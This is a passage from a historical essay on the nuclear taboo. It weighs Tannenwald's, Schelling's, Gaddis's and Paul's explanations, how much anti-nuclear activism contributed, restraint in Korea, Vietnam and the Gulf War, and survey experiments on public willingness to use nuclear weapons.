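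Governments also began to write restraint into agreements. The United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use when it joined the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 1972 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defenses, which left each country open to retaliation and so made sense only if neither intended to strike first. In 1978 the nuclear powers gave security assurances to non-nuclear states that had joined the NPT. From 1961 the UN's many new members, mostly nonaligned, passed resolutions that called for a ban on nuclear use and equated such use with crimes against humanity. The resolutions were not binding, but American officials felt obliged to "show progress" on arms control in response.

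By the late 1970s the line between nuclear and conventional weapons mattered more than the harm a particular weapon would do. The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon that killed with radiation and caused relatively little blast. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann observed that in principle it met the traditional requirements of a just war better than its reception suggested. But critics feared that a more usable bomb would blur the line, and after a public outcry President Carter decided not to build it.

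### Four routes to a taboo

Tannenwald argues that the taboo developed by four routes. In one, which she calls societal pressure, campaigners and international organizations raise moral concerns and press governments to change course. The best evidence for this route is that Eisenhower and Dulles said in private that public opinion constrained them, though they would have preferred to ignore it.

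In normative power politics, a state tries to make its rival's weapons seem illegitimate, as the Soviet Union did with its proposals to ban nuclear weapons. Moscow didn't have to believe its own argument for this to work, because the proposals appealed to people who did believe it and required Western governments to explain why they opposed a ban.

The third route is the choices of individual leaders, and Tannenwald admits that luck played a large part in it. She writes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. Eisenhower's administration does seem unlikely to have made Truman's custody decision, given how ready it was to reverse that decision. McNamara and Rusk also mattered as individuals, because they acted on their private objections while official strategy still contradicted them.

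The remaining explanation is that each time a government goes without using nuclear weapons, for whatever reason, it adds to a custom that later leaders feel obliged to keep. Holding back because of a shortage of bombs in the late 1940s would count as much as holding back on moral grounds. In 1953 the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that not using the bomb in Korea had set a precedent, and in a 1964 speech Johnson used that precedent to argue against using nuclear weapons.

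All four routes contributed to the same result in a single case, so we can't tell from the history which of them were necessary. They also depended on one another. Repeated non-use might have meant little if protesters and diplomats had not insisted that the bomb was different from other weapons, and campaigners would have had a harder task if the United States had used it in Korea.

### Schelling's bright line and Gaddis's self-deterrence

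Schelling puts less weight on campaigns. Tannenwald links Schelling's account to the idea of a focal point, a solution that people settle on without an agreement because it stands out from the alternatives. Two enemies who want to limit a war need a boundary that both can recognize. "No nuclear weapons" is such a boundary. A limit that ruled out only large ones would lead to arguments about what counts as large, with no natural stopping place. Schelling gives a similar example from the Korean War, when American planes did not bomb air bases in China, and Chinese aircraft on their way to attack touched down briefly at North Korean airstrips so that their missions started from Korea.

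Schelling's focal-point account explains better than moral revulsion does why the taboo makes no exception for small bombs that would kill no civilians. It also explains how the Soviet Union could observe the line between nuclear and conventional weapons without admitting that it did. It explains less well why that line stood out in the first place, since Eisenhower, Dulles and Radford knew a great deal about war and thought the distinction was false. Tannenwald replies that focal points depend on their context, and that people had to create this one and then defend it as weapons became smaller. Schelling's account is compatible with this, since he describes the line as a convention that opponents can undermine, and he writes of a "curse" on nuclear weapons as well as of boundaries.

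In a 1987 essay on the origins of "self-deterrence", or restraint that a state imposes on itself, the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that moral considerations help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the first decade of the Cold War, before the convention against using them had settled. His argument is strongest for the years before 1949, when no enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons and there was little record of non-use to protect. Truman's horror at the thought of another 100,000 deaths fits this argument well.

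Gaddis's moral explanation fits Eisenhower less well. In the minutes from 1953, Eisenhower worried about allies rather than morality, and by October of that year the Director of Central Intelligence was telling him that the Soviets could launch an atomic attack on the United States "tomorrow" if they accepted the risk. Tannenwald also notes that Gaddis did not connect these moral concerns to the growth of a taboo. Truman's scruples might not have outlasted his presidency, and her account better explains why the restraint also bound successors who did not share them.

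By the 1970s the aversion had spread to non-military nuclear explosions. Schelling recalls American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismissing a proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. They did so without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state.

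## How much did anti-nuclear activism contribute?

Societal pressure is one of Tannenwald's four routes to the taboo, and the one campaigners against other technologies would most like to copy. Its effect is hard to measure because protest grew when governments were testing or deploying new weapons, and leaders often had other reasons to reconsider at those times. To credit the protesters, we would have to show that leaders would have acted differently without the protests.

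### The movement

In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima broke the rules of the American occupation to hold the first rally openly demanding the abolition of the atomic bomb. The following year the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons and treat the first government to use them as a war criminal. Some 500 million people signed, though most lived in communist countries, where refusing could be risky. Tannenwald regards the petition as partly a Soviet attempt to discredit American weapons, but notes that it also appealed to people around the world. The petition condemned first use, which the taboo she describes also forbids, but Western governments could easily dismiss it because of its communist sponsorship.

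A more independent movement grew after 1 March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll dropped fallout on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's crew died. Fallout gave people far from any battlefield a personal reason to object. By July 1953 researchers had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. The body absorbs it much as it absorbs calcium, so it collects in growing bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and they eventually collected about 300,000. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 in children's teeth had risen during the early 1950s.

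*How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) describes three waves of anti-nuclear protest, each larger than the last, in the late 1940s, around 1960, and in the late 1970s and 1980s. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) formed in the United States in 1957, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) followed in Britain a few months later. CND's marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people (Wittner, 2013). Other protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into testing zones.

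Tannenwald thinks the movement contributed to the taboo in three ways. It added health and the environment to a debate that governments had largely confined to national security. People came to think of the bomb less as a big explosive and more as something like poison. Independent scientists also supplied facts when Western governments were withholding information about radiation and spreading pro-nuclear material, some of which they knew to be false.

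The movement also raised awareness of nuclear weapons as a moral issue, not only a military one. Canon John Collins, a leader of CND, told a meeting in February 1958 that whether to have them was perhaps "the supreme moral issue of our day". Finally, it mobilized public opinion, so leaders had to justify their policies to people who had previously had no say in them. SANE's newspaper advertisement in November 1957 asked readers to put loyalty to "the human community" above the traditional interests of nations.

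The mass movement strengthened an existing aversion to using nuclear weapons. Dulles was complaining about a taboo in 1953, before the Bikini test, and American polls turned against first use in the mid-1950s, before SANE or CND existed. Tannenwald accepts that the movement reflected public feeling as well as fostering it.

### The test moratorium and the test ban

When Eisenhower took office, he did not want to stop nuclear tests. But in 1957, after weapons scientists urged him to continue testing, he replied that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a digest of documents from these years, the United States could then either keep improving its weapons and look warlike, or stop testing.

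In April Dulles met four outside advisers on disarmament and set out their views for Eisenhower in a secret State Department memorandum. Further testing would certainly refine the American arsenal, he wrote, but the "slight military gains" seemed smaller than the political losses, which might lead to the country's "moral isolation". The president's science adviser, James Killian, believed that more tests would help the Soviet program more than the American one, which was a military argument for stopping. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) records that by July Eisenhower expected to have to make a political decision soon. He was inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to add any tests it really needed to the series then under way.

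The commission's chairman, John McCone, proposed a compromise that would have allowed unlimited underground testing and limited testing above ground. Dulles rejected it at a meeting in August, although he said his first reaction had been favorable. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he warned that the United States would otherwise "go it alone" as a militaristic nation without friends. He expected to lose Japan, India, and the governments likely to come to power in Britain and Germany. He considered the danger of being "isolated, encircled and strangled" greater than that of a massive atomic attack, as long as the United States could retaliate.

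Dulles was worried about foreign governments and did not mention protesters in his argument. Protest mattered to him because those governments had voters. Others at the meeting gave different reasons. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department thought the United States had implicitly committed itself by sending experts to Geneva to discuss how to monitor a ban. Killian agreed that the difficulty came from the Geneva talks, not from any radiation hazard.

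Later that month Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year. While officials were drafting the announcement, Dulles (1958), in *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, checked that an exception for peaceful explosions would not spoil the announcement's "world propaganda effect". The moratorium began that autumn and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Britain had been unwilling to stop testing until its weapons were good enough, so Congress changed the law to let the United States share more weapons information with it, which helped Britain build better nuclear weapons.

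Soviet initiative is the obvious rival explanation. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* describes Eisenhower as joining Khrushchev's unilateral halt to testing five months late. Khrushchev had just finished a series of tests, so he gave up little by stopping, and Dulles thought the halt was propaganda. But it worked as propaganda only because so many people already objected to testing. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that activists influenced Soviet policy too, through networks of scientists and physicians that crossed the Iron Curtain. If he is right, the Soviet initiative was partly a result of activism.

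Turning the moratorium into a treaty took five more years, and the obstacles were mostly technical. The Geneva experts had thought their proposed monitoring system could reliably detect underground explosions of 5 kilotons. American tests later in 1958 suggested that the true figure was about 20, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb. The Americans therefore wanted more inspections, and the Soviets resisted them. By 1959 the United States was prepared to settle for a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Eisenhower believed that public anger would eventually force the country to stop those tests anyway, so it might as well get something in return.

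The 1963 treaty also left out underground tests, an omission that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) attributes to the Soviet side. This fits the findings of Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who took part in the protests of the 1980s as a student and later studied whether such activism had made a difference. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concludes that protest can put arms control on the agenda and help a finished treaty through the Senate, but has little influence over the terms negotiators agree on.

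Activists nevertheless contributed directly to the treaty. In November 1962 President Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, the co-chair of SANE, to convince Khrushchev that he sincerely wanted a ban. Cousins went back and forth between the two leaders and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced new negotiations. Glenn Seaborg, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, later credited the treaty to persistent pressure from leaders and movements around the world, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, agreed that world opinion was the main cause. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said that SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling deserved most of the credit for pushing the president towards the treaty.

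These men knew how the decision was made, and none was an outside campaigner promoting a movement. But Kennedy had other motives. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* calls Cousins's role critical but says the Cuban missile crisis gave the effort new impetus. Kennedy also hoped a ban would make it harder for China to get the bomb. Another account, *The emergence of cooperation* (2009), gives a key role to a community of American experts whose theories about nuclear war taught leaders to think in terms of arms control. Their influence can explain why both governments came to see limits as useful, but it explains less well why the first limit was on testing, an idea that had not appealed to Eisenhower and that his weapons scientists opposed.

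### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb became a public issue in June 1977, when the Washington Post reported that the government was seeking money to produce it. The army wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany. Critics called it a bomb that killed people and spared buildings. The anti-nuclear movement, which had faded while activists concentrated on Vietnam, revived to oppose it. Tannenwald argues that the outcry can only be explained by a strengthening taboo, because the weapon was hardly more inhumane than the much larger warheads already in the arsenal.

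President Carter shared some of the critics' discomfort. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in his memoirs that Carter did not want the world to think of him as an ogre. Carter therefore wanted European governments to ask for the weapon and take some of the blame. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, would accept it only if another country on the European mainland did too. In April 1978 Carter postponed production.

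One interpretation is that Carter gave up the neutron bomb because no ally would commit itself, and that protest was incidental. Carter might well have gone ahead if Schmidt had volunteered. But domestic opposition may help explain why Schmidt was reluctant to stand alone. Much of it came from his own party, where Egon Bahr had called the bomb a perversion of thought. The Soviet government also campaigned hard against the bomb, which may have enlarged the protests, although, as with the Stockholm Appeal, that does not mean the people who joined them were insincere.

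President Reagan reversed Carter's decision in 1981 and had neutron weapons built, but he kept them in the United States. Wittner says that resistance in Europe made the administration abandon its plans to deploy them there.

### The Freeze and Reagan's change of tone

In 1980 American peace groups began to unite behind a proposal by the defense analyst Randall Forsberg for a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and polls put its support at 70 to 80 percent. In Western Europe activists mainly opposed NATO's plan to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles. Wittner estimates that five million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1983.

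Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents had negotiated. According to Knopf, the Reagan administration planned to finish a large program of new weapons before it negotiated with Moscow, and the Freeze made it start talking sooner. In a radio address in April 1982, Reagan said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them.

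Congress also had leverage because it controlled funding. It paid for only 50 MX missiles, large new land-based weapons, of the 200 originally planned. Robert McFarlane, another of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that winning votes for such funding required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". The administration even kept to the limits in SALT II, an arms treaty that Reagan had denounced and the Senate had never ratified.

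In October 1983 Reagan told his Secretary of State, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Shultz was horrified, but he also recalled "feeling political pressure" over the missiles in Europe. On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Wittner stresses that this was more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so Gorbachev cannot have caused the change.

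Other things could explain the friendlier tone of Reagan's January 1984 speech. He seems to have disliked nuclear weapons already, and Knopf credits the Freeze only with helping to draw out this "latent streak". In November 1983 a NATO exercise alarmed the Soviet leadership, and Reagan wrote in his diary that month that he should reassure Moscow that nobody intended to attack. By January his new weapons were in production, the missiles were arriving in Europe, and he faced an election. He was in a position to sound friendlier, and someone who credits his military buildup would explain the speech that way.

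Protest affected the dispute over Europe's missiles in an unexpected way. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union removed its comparable missiles. In the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, a summary of a discussion of Wittner's work, the retired arms negotiator Stan Riveles calls this a ploy to win public support for deployment, since officials expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow refused, and the United States deployed the missiles. NATO had already promised in 1979 to negotiate while it prepared to deploy, so some talks were likely even without the demonstrations.

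Gorbachev accepted the zero option in 1987. Kenneth Adelman, who ran Reagan's arms control agency, said that "we had to take yes for an answer", and Shultz thought that withdrawing the offer would be "political dynamite". The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished the missiles. Riveles and Wittner can both be right about the offer, because officials made it to manage public opinion and public opinion later kept them from withdrawing it.

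Much of the case for activism's influence in the 1980s concerns Gorbachev. He declared a halt to Soviet tests in 1985, which Wittner says he did on the advice of Bernard Lown, a founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. In February 1987 Gorbachev privately told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that separating the European missiles from the dispute over missile defense would be a response to world public opinion. Abrams (2001), a review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, finds the evidence for the scientists' influence powerful. Many Americans have preferred to think that Reagan's military spending forced the Soviet Union to give way, which the review calls a conservative myth. Economic strain probably made Gorbachev want to spend less on weapons, but it did not determine which missiles he gave up or what he conceded about them.

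### Separating cause from accompaniment

Private records are the best evidence that protest influenced leaders, because politicians have less reason to flatter the public in secret. They are still not conclusive, since an official arguing with the Defense Department may cite world opinion to support what he already wants. Dulles is a fairly good witness here because he said that he regretted giving up tests and had at first liked McCone's compromise. Wittner's many quotations from worried officials are weaker evidence. They show that leaders noticed the movement and often resented it, but not that they would otherwise have decided differently. The historian David Patterson, commenting on Wittner's work at the Wilson Center event, accepted his broad thesis but considered the movement only one of several important influences on fairly pragmatic leaders.

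The anti-nuclear movement shrank from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, yet governments concluded the NPT and the American-Soviet agreements of 1972 in those years, so arms control evidently did not always need a mass movement. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) statistically tested whether protest influenced American decisions to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. He found that it was a significant source of those decisions after taking other factors into account. The test covers one country and a small number of decisions, so it cannot settle much by itself, but it does suggest that Knopf's case studies were not just chosen to show the movement at its most successful.

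Countries that did not permit protest offer another comparison. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history within two months. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had objected privately, but there was no public movement to support him. Kennedy had a stronger military case for testing after the Soviet series, but he waited nearly eight months before resuming atmospheric tests. Dean Rusk had warned him of a serious political reaction. China, which also had no protest movement, never signed the 1963 treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

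France is a less clear case. It was a democracy and also refused to sign, but it moved its tests underground in the mid-1970s after protests across the Pacific and a case that Australia and New Zealand brought before the World Court. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. It means this as a criticism, since pressure on only one side could weaken that side. But the difference also suggests that protest had some influence. If protest had merely accompanied decisions that governments were making for strategic reasons, there would be less reason for democracies to respond to it differently.

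### Tests, deployment, use and stockpiles

The evidence that activism mattered is strongest for nuclear testing. Protest made tests an urgent diplomatic issue, and without it the 1958 moratorium would probably not have happened when it did. Protest also contributed greatly to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev also played a part. The treaty reduced fallout, which had been the protesters' best issue, and many activists stopped protesting even though the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The later tests were all underground.

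The evidence that activism affected deployment is mixed. Campaigners helped keep neutron weapons out of Europe and cut the MX program, and in both cases they could work through institutions able to block the weapons, such as an allied government or Congress. The United States deployed cruise and Pershing missiles in Europe despite the largest demonstrations of the Cold War.

Activism's effect on the use of nuclear weapons is harder to judge, because protesters are not known to have stopped any nuclear attack that a leader had ordered. They influenced leaders indirectly, by giving Eisenhower and Dulles more reason for their belief that world opinion would punish them for using the bomb. That probably mattered, but it was one restraint among several, and fear of escalation would have remained without it.

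Activism had the least effect on the number of weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 7,000 warheads in 1958 to about 28,000 in 1963, during the movement's second wave. The world total kept rising until 1986, three years after the mass demonstrations in Europe. The INF Treaty removed fewer than 3,000 missiles when the world still had more than 60,000 warheads. The deep cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended and the movement had sharply declined.

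## How strong is the taboo when it is tested?

A norm is easy to keep when there is little reason to break it, so the best evidence of the nuclear taboo's strength comes from wars in which a government could have gained something by using a nuclear weapon and had little fear of nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald compared four American cases: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. She left out direct confrontations between the superpowers because the threat of mutual destruction could explain restraint there without a taboo.

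She examines what officials said to each other. If only material interests mattered, they would have discussed escalation, the supply of bombs, suitable targets and the alternatives. If a taboo mattered, they would also have raised it, either because breaking it would do political damage or because they believed in it. She also asks whether the burden of proof fell on the officials who wanted to use the weapon or on those who objected.

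### Japan and Korea

In 1945 the few officials who had doubts about using the atomic bomb were the ones who had to justify their position. The US government had expected to use the bomb on Germany, and when Germany surrendered first, most of those who knew about the bomb assumed that Japan would be the target. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons" of modern war.

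Five years later the burden had begun to shift. In late November 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened the American-led forces with defeat. Truman gave reporters the impression that he was actively considering atomic weapons, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against using them except in the most compelling circumstances. They had few bombs, which they wanted to keep for Europe, and saw few good targets in Korea. They also feared that a disappointing attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

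Those reasons would have been enough even for officials with no scruples. But a State Department officer warned that month that atomic bombs would have a "vastly different" effect on world opinion even if their military results were the same as those of ordinary bombs. The atomic bomb, he wrote, had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Officials from poorer countries were suggesting that the United States would use atomic bombs on Asians but not on Europeans.

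Some of the evidence is more plainly moral. Truman recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. General Matthew Ridgway, who took over command in Korea in April 1951, later called using nuclear weapons "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or for national survival. Both were speaking in hindsight, when restraint had become something to be proud of. Ridgway's exception for retaliation also mattered in practice, since Washington had authorized him to use atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

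Officers disagreed about whether Korea had suitable targets, and Tannenwald noticed that those who wanted to use the bomb tended to be the ones who found them. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and barely marked it. He reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy the dam, but Truman refused to use them. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins research group found that there were many large targets but that almost no troops had trained for nuclear combat.

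Tannenwald suggests that Truman's distaste for the bomb had slowed preparations, and that the taboo therefore worked partly by leaving the army unready. That may be right, but if a shortage of trained troops counts as an effect of the taboo, hardly any military reason for restraint could count as evidence against it.

Better evidence comes from people who wanted to use the bomb and lost the argument. General K. D. Nichols, a leading Pentagon authority on nuclear weapons, proposed using them against China to show that the United States was willing to use anything in its arsenal. He complained that many Americans opposed this for "idealistic, moral, or other reasons". General James Gavin thought the country had lacked "the moral courage" to hit worthwhile targets in the summer of 1950. Neither man had reason to exaggerate the taboo's merits, though people who lose policy arguments often blame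 their opponents' sentimentality.

Eisenhower's government came closer to using the bomb in Korea than Truman's did. The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, so scarcity was no longer a constraint. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China. As General Collins outlined it, American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then hit them with tactical atomic weapons. The attack was planned for the following year, but within weeks of the approval the Chinese accepted terms for a truce. Tannenwald argues that the taboo gained time by discouraging a casual resort to the bomb, but it did not stop the council from approving a plan that would have violated both the taboo and the norm against gas.

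### Vietnam

Tannenwald's *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* calls this war one of the strongest tests of the taboo. The United States accepted a humiliating defeat by a small country that had no nuclear weapons. Ports, bridges, railways and airfields would have made good targets for small warheads. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that such attacks might well have killed fewer people than the war did. He also recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese warheads had mattered very little.

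Fear of a wider conventional war mattered more. Johnson's officials worried that invading North Vietnam or using nuclear weapons there would bring China into the war, and that they might then need nuclear weapons to defeat China. The Joint Chiefs thought the risk was much lower. They remarked that the possibility of using nuclear weapons at some point was "of course why we spend billions to have them". Since officials disagreed about the danger of escalation, their political and moral views probably influenced how much risk they saw.

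George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, warned Johnson that a nuclear attack on China would expose the United States to the charge that it used these weapons only on people who were not white. McNamara said in November 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which the government would consider using them. At a conference in 1997 he denied that world opinion had played any part in this, and said that using them had been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". Tannenwald finds the denial implausible, given how much opinion affected other decisions about the war. Because McNamara gave both military and moral reasons, we also cannot tell whether the moral one would have been enough if using the weapons had been militarily desirable.

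The clearest sign of a taboo comes from Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military. In 1965 he described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would launch metal projectiles, so that people on the ground would suffer only conventional effects. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners unanimously opposed all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive "in anger", regardless of where it happened or what effects it had.

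This is what we would expect if people had absorbed a taboo, because the usual moral objections to nuclear weapons concern radiation and the killing of civilians, and Cohen had removed most of the basis for those objections. We would also expect it of someone who cared only about precedent, since any nuclear explosion in war would blur the line that Schelling thought worth protecting. The story also comes from Cohen himself, an enthusiast who thought his audience was being irrational.

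In early 1968 North Vietnamese forces besieged a Marine garrison at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study nuclear options, but Washington quickly shut it down for fear of a leak. President Johnson repeatedly asked his generals to assure him that they could hold the base without nuclear weapons. They held it, so he never had to decide whether to break the taboo to save the garrison.

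Nixon had fewer inhibitions about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and a few associates drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive bombing of North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on the mountain passes of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. A separate secret study examined using nuclear weapons on the railways from China. Nixon dropped the plan after huge antiwar protests in October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use on any concrete occasion, which Tannenwald thinks is an overstatement. Tannenwald treats the episode as a case of the taboo restraining a leader who did not share it. But the protests were against the war as a whole, and most of Duck Hook was conventional, so its cancellation is weaker evidence of a nuclear taboo than of public opposition to the war.

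### The Gulf War

By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, top officials barely discussed using nuclear weapons. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that "we're not going to let that genie loose". William Webster, the director of the CIA, said that breaking the taboo would be so "appalling" that nobody should consider it. Tannenwald notes that desert conditions suited small nuclear weapons, which could have hit massed troops far from any city. But Powell's memoirs describe a staff study, which he found unnerving, that concluded it would take a considerable number of tactical nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armored division spread out in the desert. He showed the study to Cheney and then had it destroyed.

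Nuclear weapons were less useful in Kuwait than Tannenwald suggests, and the coalition was winning without them. Their limited military usefulness probably explains their non-use as well as the taboo does. The taboo better explains how officials talked, since people do not usually use words like "appalling" for a weapon that is merely unnecessary.

The government was much less scrupulous about threats. American officials had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons, but they hinted to Saddam Hussein that they might, a policy Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". The bluff could work only if Saddam did not believe that the taboo bound the United States.

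No single explanation fits the evidence from all three later wars. Truman, McNamara and Rusk seem to have had real moral objections, while Eisenhower and Nixon mostly feared what others would think. Military doubts mattered in Korea and the Gulf, and fear of a wider war mattered in Vietnam. Worry about setting a precedent, which many later writers emphasize, hardly appears in the records from Korea. Tannenwald finds only scant evidence of it before the 1960s, when officials became concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons.

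### Reputation and wargames

In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (1995) lists five cases in which a state without nuclear weapons attacked one that had them: China in Korea, North Vietnam against the United States, Egypt and Syria against Israel in 1973, Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, and Iraq's attacks on Israel in 1991. The attackers evidently did not expect a nuclear reply. They may have been relying on a taboo, but they may also have thought the stakes were too small for their enemies to use nuclear weapons.

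In his later book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), Paul called the restraint a tradition, kept largely for the sake of reputation, instead of a taboo. This better describes the restraint of governments that plan for first use and refuse to renounce it. It is also more worrying, since a leader facing military defeat on home territory might decide to sacrifice that reputation. None of the American cases tests this possibility. In Vietnam, for example, the United States could lose the war without being defeated on its own territory.

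A leader could fear that using a nuclear weapon would damage their country's reputation or lead to sanctions without believing that nuclear weapons are morally worse than other bombs. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, points out that using a nuclear weapon against a state that has none might look like weakness, particularly if the attack failed to achieve its aim. Other countries might also impose severe sanctions on the attacker's allies.

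Because leaders have faced so few real decisions about using nuclear weapons, some researchers have turned to wargames, in which people play governments in an imagined crisis. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of Cold War games that included senior American officials. The players chose not to launch nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. These reasons fit Paul's account better than Tannenwald's. The Belfer Center's seminar notice for Pauly's work, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, explains that he studied officials because the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

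The records may understate how much morality mattered. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines political-military games at RAND in the 1950s. Many of the staff there had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly. As the paper's title implies, people can make a moral choice and describe it in strategic terms. Among strategists, it may be easier to object that using nuclear weapons would be ineffective than that it would be wrong.

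A game also has no real consequences, which could make players either bolder or more cautious than they would be in office. Planners' scenarios, unlike many games, regularly include nuclear use. *Politically Unthinkable* (2024) examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenarios should include the political difficulties of crossing the nuclear threshold. American debates about a Soviet first strike, for instance, concentrated on whether the missiles could carry it out. This criticism is fair and applies to survey research too.

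### What publics say

American opinion about the 1945 atomic bombings has changed. Just after the war, only 4.5 percent of Americans opposed using any atomic bombs on Japan, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. When pollsters repeated the question in 2015, 14.4 percent did, and another 31.6 percent would have preferred a demonstration on an unpopulated area. In the same poll, 28.5 percent supported Truman's decision to drop both bombs. This shift may suggest that the public had absorbed the taboo.

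Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino objected that respondents to such polls never faced a choice like Truman's. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a scenario in which terrorists were building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria and the president could attack it with nuclear or conventional weapons. It was a survey experiment, in which respondents were randomly assigned to versions that differed in how likely each attack was to succeed, so that any difference in the answers could be attributed to those odds. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear attack when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Most respondents who opposed the nuclear attack seemed to fear setting a precedent that could lead other states to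 use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

In the best-known experiment, conducted in July 2015, Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started and that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. According to War on the Rocks, the president could either invade, which would likely kill 20,000 more Americans, or attack a major Iranian city from the air. Depending on the version, the air attack was a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that killed 2 million, or a conventional strike that killed 100,000.

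*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) found that about 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 people, and about 48 percent still preferred it when it would kill 2 million. About 67 percent preferred a conventional attack that would kill 100,000. The 11-point gap between the two attacks with the same death toll is a rough measure of how much the nuclear stigma mattered to these respondents, but the prospect of saving American soldiers mattered a good deal more.

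Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president had already ordered the attack. Sagan told a Harvard audience that about 60 percent approved of killing 100,000 Iranians with a nuclear weapon and almost 60 percent approved of killing 2 million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). So more people will accept a nuclear attack than would choose one, which matters because presidents do not hold a vote before ordering an attack.

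Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and published the results in 2022 as *Kettles of Hawks*. They found that willingness to use nuclear weapons was not unique to Americans, which counts against the idea that the American results merely reflect unusually hawkish voters. But all four countries have nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence about publics elsewhere.

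### Why the results move

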